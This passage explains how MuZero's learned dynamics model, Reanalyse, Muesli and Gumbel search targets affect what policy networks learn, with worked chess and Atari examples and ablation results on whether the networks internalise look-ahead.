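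With hundreds of simulations, the contrast with AlphaZero mostly disappears, because both methods build a deep tree and both targets then depend mainly on the Q-values. In the three-move position, AlphaZero's target after 800 simulations gives Z a probability of 0.96, and the Gumbel target gives it almost exactly 1, so the push on Z is +0.76 with AlphaZero and +0.80 with Gumbel. Sequential Halving still divides its visits more evenly among the leading moves, which gives more reliable values for the alternatives but a shallower tree below the favourite. It is hard to guess whether that would encourage a network to compare lines internally.

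Nobody seems to have looked for internal look-ahead in a Gumbel-trained network. Sandmann and colleagues review studies of Leela's chess networks, the Sokoban agents and a Go network called Leela Zero, but none of Gumbel training. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examines how MuZero's search uses the hidden states of its learned model, which is a separate question from what the policy network computes in one pass.

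A good first step would be to compare look-ahead in the two Othello programs that reached equal strength in equal time, since a difference in strength could not explain any difference found. Wu and colleagues have published their code and trained models. However, their networks have only three residual blocks, which leaves little room for following a line of play, so a negative result might be due more to the networks' size than to their training.

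## How does MuZero's learned model change what the network is taught?

MuZero's search uses a learned model in place of the rules, so the model has to predict what follows from each move. Training the model pushes the network to represent a position in a way that supports predictions several moves ahead. But the training program supplies the moves for those predictions, and the policy for the current position still learns only to match a search result. The network therefore learns representations that could help it look ahead, but training doesn't require it to look ahead in a single forward pass.

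### Three functions in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

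The representation function $h$ turns the observations $o$, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a new hidden state and a reward $r$, the points the move scores. The superscript on $s$ is the number of imagined moves since the real position. The prediction function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

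The search is still a program much like AlphaZero's, except that each simulation runs $g$ and $f$ once each to add a new hidden state to the tree. The search gets a list of legal moves only at the root. Further down, it relies on the policy output to give illegal moves almost no probability. The network soon learns to do this because such moves never occur in its training games. MuZero's tree shows the moves searched, but each position in it is an array of numbers with no assigned meaning.

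A raw MuZero network runs $h$ and $f$ once each and never runs $g$. In board games, $h$ has 16 residual blocks (small groups of convolutional layers), compared with 20 in AlphaZero's network, so the raw network has slightly less room for calculation. During search, however, a hidden state three moves into the tree has passed through $h$ once and $g$ three times, or 64 blocks in all. MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero at Go despite its smaller network, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may carry earlier calculations forward, so that each use of $g$ deepens the analysis.

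### One training example

A training example consists of a position from a recorded game and the next five moves. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, write MuZero's loss as

$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $K$ is 5 in the original experiments. The policy loss $l^p$ compares the network's move probabilities with the visit distribution $\pi$ from the search at each position. The other losses compare its values with the value target $z$ and its rewards with the observed reward $u$.

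Suppose White gives up a rook with check, Black's king captures it, and White checks with the queen. The king retreats, White's queen takes Black's queen, and White wins. The table shows the most probable move in each policy target. The probabilities are invented, and values are from the point of view of the player to move.

| Hidden state | Last move supplied to $g$ | Policy target | Value target |
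|---|---|---|---|
| $s^0$ | None | Rook check, 0.93 | +1 |
| $s^1$ | Rook check | King takes rook, 0.98 | −1 |
| $s^2$ | King takes rook | Queen check, 0.95 | +1 |
| $s^3$ | Queen check | King retreats, 0.90 | −1 |
| $s^4$ | King retreats | Queen takes queen, 0.97 | +1 |
| $s^5$ | Queen takes queen | No move above 0.40 | −1 |

Chess has no points to score before the end of the game, so MuZero leaves out the reward loss in board games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero also has to predict the points. If the player eats a pellet worth 10 points on the third move, $g$ should predict a reward of 10 when it produces $s^3$, and 0 when it produces $s^1$ and $s^2$. The value target is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's estimate of the position after them, with a discount of 0.997 per move. If the pellet is the only reward in those ten moves and the search's estimate of the later position is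 500, the target for $s^0$ is $0.997^2 \times 10 + 0.997^{10} \times 500$, or about 495.

### Why predicting later steps is not yet look-ahead

The errors in every row of the table send gradients back through $g$ to $h$. This pushes $h$ to keep in $s^0$ whatever matters to the predictions over the next five moves. For example, if a black bishop guards the square where the queen would give check, $s^0$ has to preserve that fact, or the predictions from $s^2$ will be wrong. It can drop details that affect none of the predictions.

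However, the network could predict all six rows well without internal look-ahead, even if $s^0$ only recorded where every piece stood. The training program gives $g$ White's rook sacrifice and the king's capture as inputs, so $h$ doesn't have to work out either move. Then $g$ could update the record one move at a time, and $f$ could evaluate each resulting position, so the network would never have to represent the king's capture when choosing the rook check.

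The first row describes the training pressure on the policy output for the current position, which is the same as in AlphaZero. The search followed the line by calling $g$ repeatedly and gave the rook check 0.93, but the policy output only has to match that result.

The two pressures can still interact, because all the predictions start from $s^0$. To predict the king's retreat, $g$ needs information about the king's escape squares, and the policy output can use the same information to judge the rook check. The representation function $h$ could also compute a likely continuation in advance, leaving less for $g$ to compute. But $g$ has 16 blocks of its own for each move, so this may be unnecessary. MuZero also halves the gradient at the start of each use of $g$, which scales the fifth step's influence on $h$ by 1/32.

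KataGo's extra output requires more foresight in one respect, since it has to predict the opponent's next search without being given the move KataGo will play first. OptionZero, a variant of MuZero by Huang and colleagues, goes further by adding an output that predicts a whole sequence of likely moves from one hidden state. The sequence continues while the combined probability of its moves stays above 0.5. If every move has a probability of 0.8, the sequence contains three moves, because $0.8^3$ is 0.51 and $0.8^4$ is 0.41.

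Across 26 Atari games, OptionZero's average human-normalized score was 1,054% with sequences of up to three moves and 1,026% with up to six, compared with 923% for MuZero. On this scale, random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The search uses the sequences to jump ahead several moves at once, so the gain may come from searching deeper.

### What the hidden states contain

Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the hidden state that $g$ predicts to match the one $h$ would produce from the real next position. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), which found that the learned dynamics can diverge significantly from the real ones.

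Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a loss that trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations from its hidden states. On four of five tasks, MuZero began to improve sooner, but the contribution of search hardly changed. The difference was clearest in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a double pendulum. One version of MuZero scored above zero there only with the reconstruction loss, which suggests that the hidden states learned with the ordinary loss lacked information needed for search.

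More recent work on these representations includes *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees for MuZero-style training in a much simpler setting, linear systems with random noise. To show that the policy looks ahead, researchers would have to find the likely follow-up move in $s^0$, before $g$ has received any move, and show that the policy uses it.

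### Switching search off

MuZero uses search to produce policy targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified *Ms. Pac-Man* called Minipacman, three control tasks, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scored each version of MuZero on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full program.

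| Version | Search behind the targets | Moves in training | Moves in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One move deep | Raw policy | Raw policy | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full | Raw policy | Raw policy | 68.5 |
| Data | One move deep | Full search | Raw policy | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full search | Raw policy | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full | Full search | Full search | 100 |

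The One-Step version also trained its model to predict one step ahead instead of five, so the missing search does not fully explain its low score.

With search in both parts of training, the raw network kept about 90% of the full program's score on the median task. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari, where MuZero played well using only its policy network. This suggested to them that the policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". The evidence is the network's scores, which don't show what happens inside it. Many of these tasks may need little calculation, and Hamrick's group warns that they may not test sophisticated reasoning.

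The raw network did much worse in Go and Acrobot, where Learn+Data scored 55.5 and 32.6. In Go, its win rate against the program Pachi was 40%, compared with 72% for full MuZero, a difference of about 235 Elo. The drop in Sokoban was smaller, from 97% of levels solved to 85%.

Sokoban also gives the clearest evidence that the search's targets matter. The Data version scored 0 there, even though a full search chose its moves in training. The Learn version scored 69.4 with full-search targets and no search in its training games. But the DRC learned Sokoban from reward alone, so the game doesn't require such targets.

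Shallow searches could also produce useful targets. Hamrick's group kept the number of simulations the same but limited how far ahead the search could go, then tested the raw networks. In most tasks the depth made little difference. Deeper trees did better in Go and Sokoban, though a limit of two moves still gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the network worse. Much of what these networks learned from search could therefore have come from comparing the immediate results of different moves, which fits with Gumbel MuZero's success with two simulations.

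### Where the model is least reliable

AlphaZero's search can use the rules for every move, including moves it has never played, whereas MuZero's model learns only from moves in its training games. He et al. tested how well the model handles other moves in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game *Breakout*. They fed sequences of moves into trained models and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones.

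The model's error was close to zero over short sequences that the agent itself would play, but it grew with sequence length and was larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to play. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching deeper does little to help find a better policy if the model predicts that the policy will do badly.

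He and colleagues then searched with the learned model, using random playouts inside it instead of the value network. When every move had the same prior, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than a search with the real environment. With the trained priors, long searches gave limited improvements over the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and never beat it in *Breakout*. The priors therefore save simulations and also keep the search among moves whose results the model can predict.

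The value network has a similar weakness. Hamrick's group gave trained agents a breadth-first search, which tries moves without using the priors and picks the one with the highest value. The agents' scores fell sharply, even with an exact simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations were enough to compare all five possible actions, yet the agent played much worse than its policy network did without search, probably because the value network had been trained on few of the positions that follow unlikely moves. One-step targets can have the same problem because they also depend on such values.

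A surprising but strong move gets few simulations because its prior is low, and those simulations are less accurate than the rest. In the three-move position from earlier, a correct search of 100 simulations raises the probability of the winning move, Z, from 0.20 to 0.89. If an error in the model gives Z a Q-value of −0.1 instead of 1, the closed form gives a target of about 0.12, so training makes Z less likely. MuZero can recover if exploration leads it to play Z in a real game, because the model then trains on what actually followed.

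This problem may be smaller in board games, which He's group did not test. In Go, MuZero's search was as strong as a search with the real rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds it had in training. But good results over whole games don't rule out errors on rare moves.

### New targets for old positions

Stored training examples go out of date as the network improves. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore developed Reanalyse, a variant of MuZero that searches stored positions again with the latest network. It used the new search results as policy targets in 80% of updates. It also drew an average of 2 training samples per stored position instead of 0.1, so it needed less new play. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731% of the human level, compared with 431% for the best earlier method without a learned model.

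Suppose the first search gave the rook check 6% of its visits because the value network misjudged the position after the sacrifice. Once the value network has improved, a new search might give the move 93%. Without Reanalyse, the policy network would keep training towards the old 6% as long as the example stayed in storage.

Reanalyse changes the search results for a stored game but not the moves that were played. If White played a quiet move instead of the sacrifice, the model still trains on what followed the quiet move. The new search evaluates the sacrifice using what the model has learned from other games, so the policy may get a better target, but the model gets no new evidence about the sacrifice.

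This matters most when the agent can't play and has only a fixed set of recorded games. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) used Reanalyse in this setting, in a program called MuZero Unplugged, and beat earlier methods on Atari and continuous control. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examined where MuZero Unplugged might fail, including when the recorded games cover too few situations. Its alternative replaced the tree search with a single step of the model, which gives the model's errors less chance to build up. This method outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the Atari benchmark and reached one of the benchmark scores in 1 hour instead of 17.8.

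### Learning without deep search

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, removed deep search from training as well as from play. Their agent, also called Muesli, learns a model like MuZero's but uses it to look only one step ahead when updating the policy. It estimates each move's Q-value as the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next hidden state. The policy target is then

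$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(a), -1, 1)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{adv}(a)$ is how much better the move is than the position's average, divided by the typical size of such differences. The clip function limits it to between −1 and 1, so a single large value can't dominate the target. In the three-move position, if the typical size is 1, the target raises Z from 0.20 to 0.40. Muesli combines this target with an update based on the rewards from actual play.

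On 57 Atari games, Muesli's median score was 1,041% of the human level and MuZero's was 1,047%, each with a standard error of 40 points. The two programs used very similar networks and the same amount of play, so deep search made no measurable difference. With a smaller network, Muesli beat a version that used tree search, perhaps because the smaller model was too inaccurate for deep search.

In 9×9 Go, by contrast, a MuZero-style program with 150 simulations per move was stronger than Muesli. Adding search to the trained Muesli agent closed only part of the gap, so search probably helped during training too. Muesli, which learned from self-play, still won about 75% of its games against Pachi without search, and Hessel and colleagues believed no program had done this before without deep search. Hamrick's group reported only 40% against Pachi for a raw network trained with full search. The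 networks and amounts of training differ too much to show which targets were better, but one-step targets can clearly produce a strong raw Go player.

The Muesli experiments also test whether predicting later steps helps the network choose its current move. The model trains on five steps, although the policy update uses only the first. When Hessel's group trained the model on just one step, Atari scores fell. They fell further when the model predicted rewards and values, but not the policy, at later steps. The model shares layers with the policy network, so learning to predict later moves apparently gave those layers information that improved the current choice. That information could be a better description of the present situation or could include the likely next moves, and the scores don't show which.
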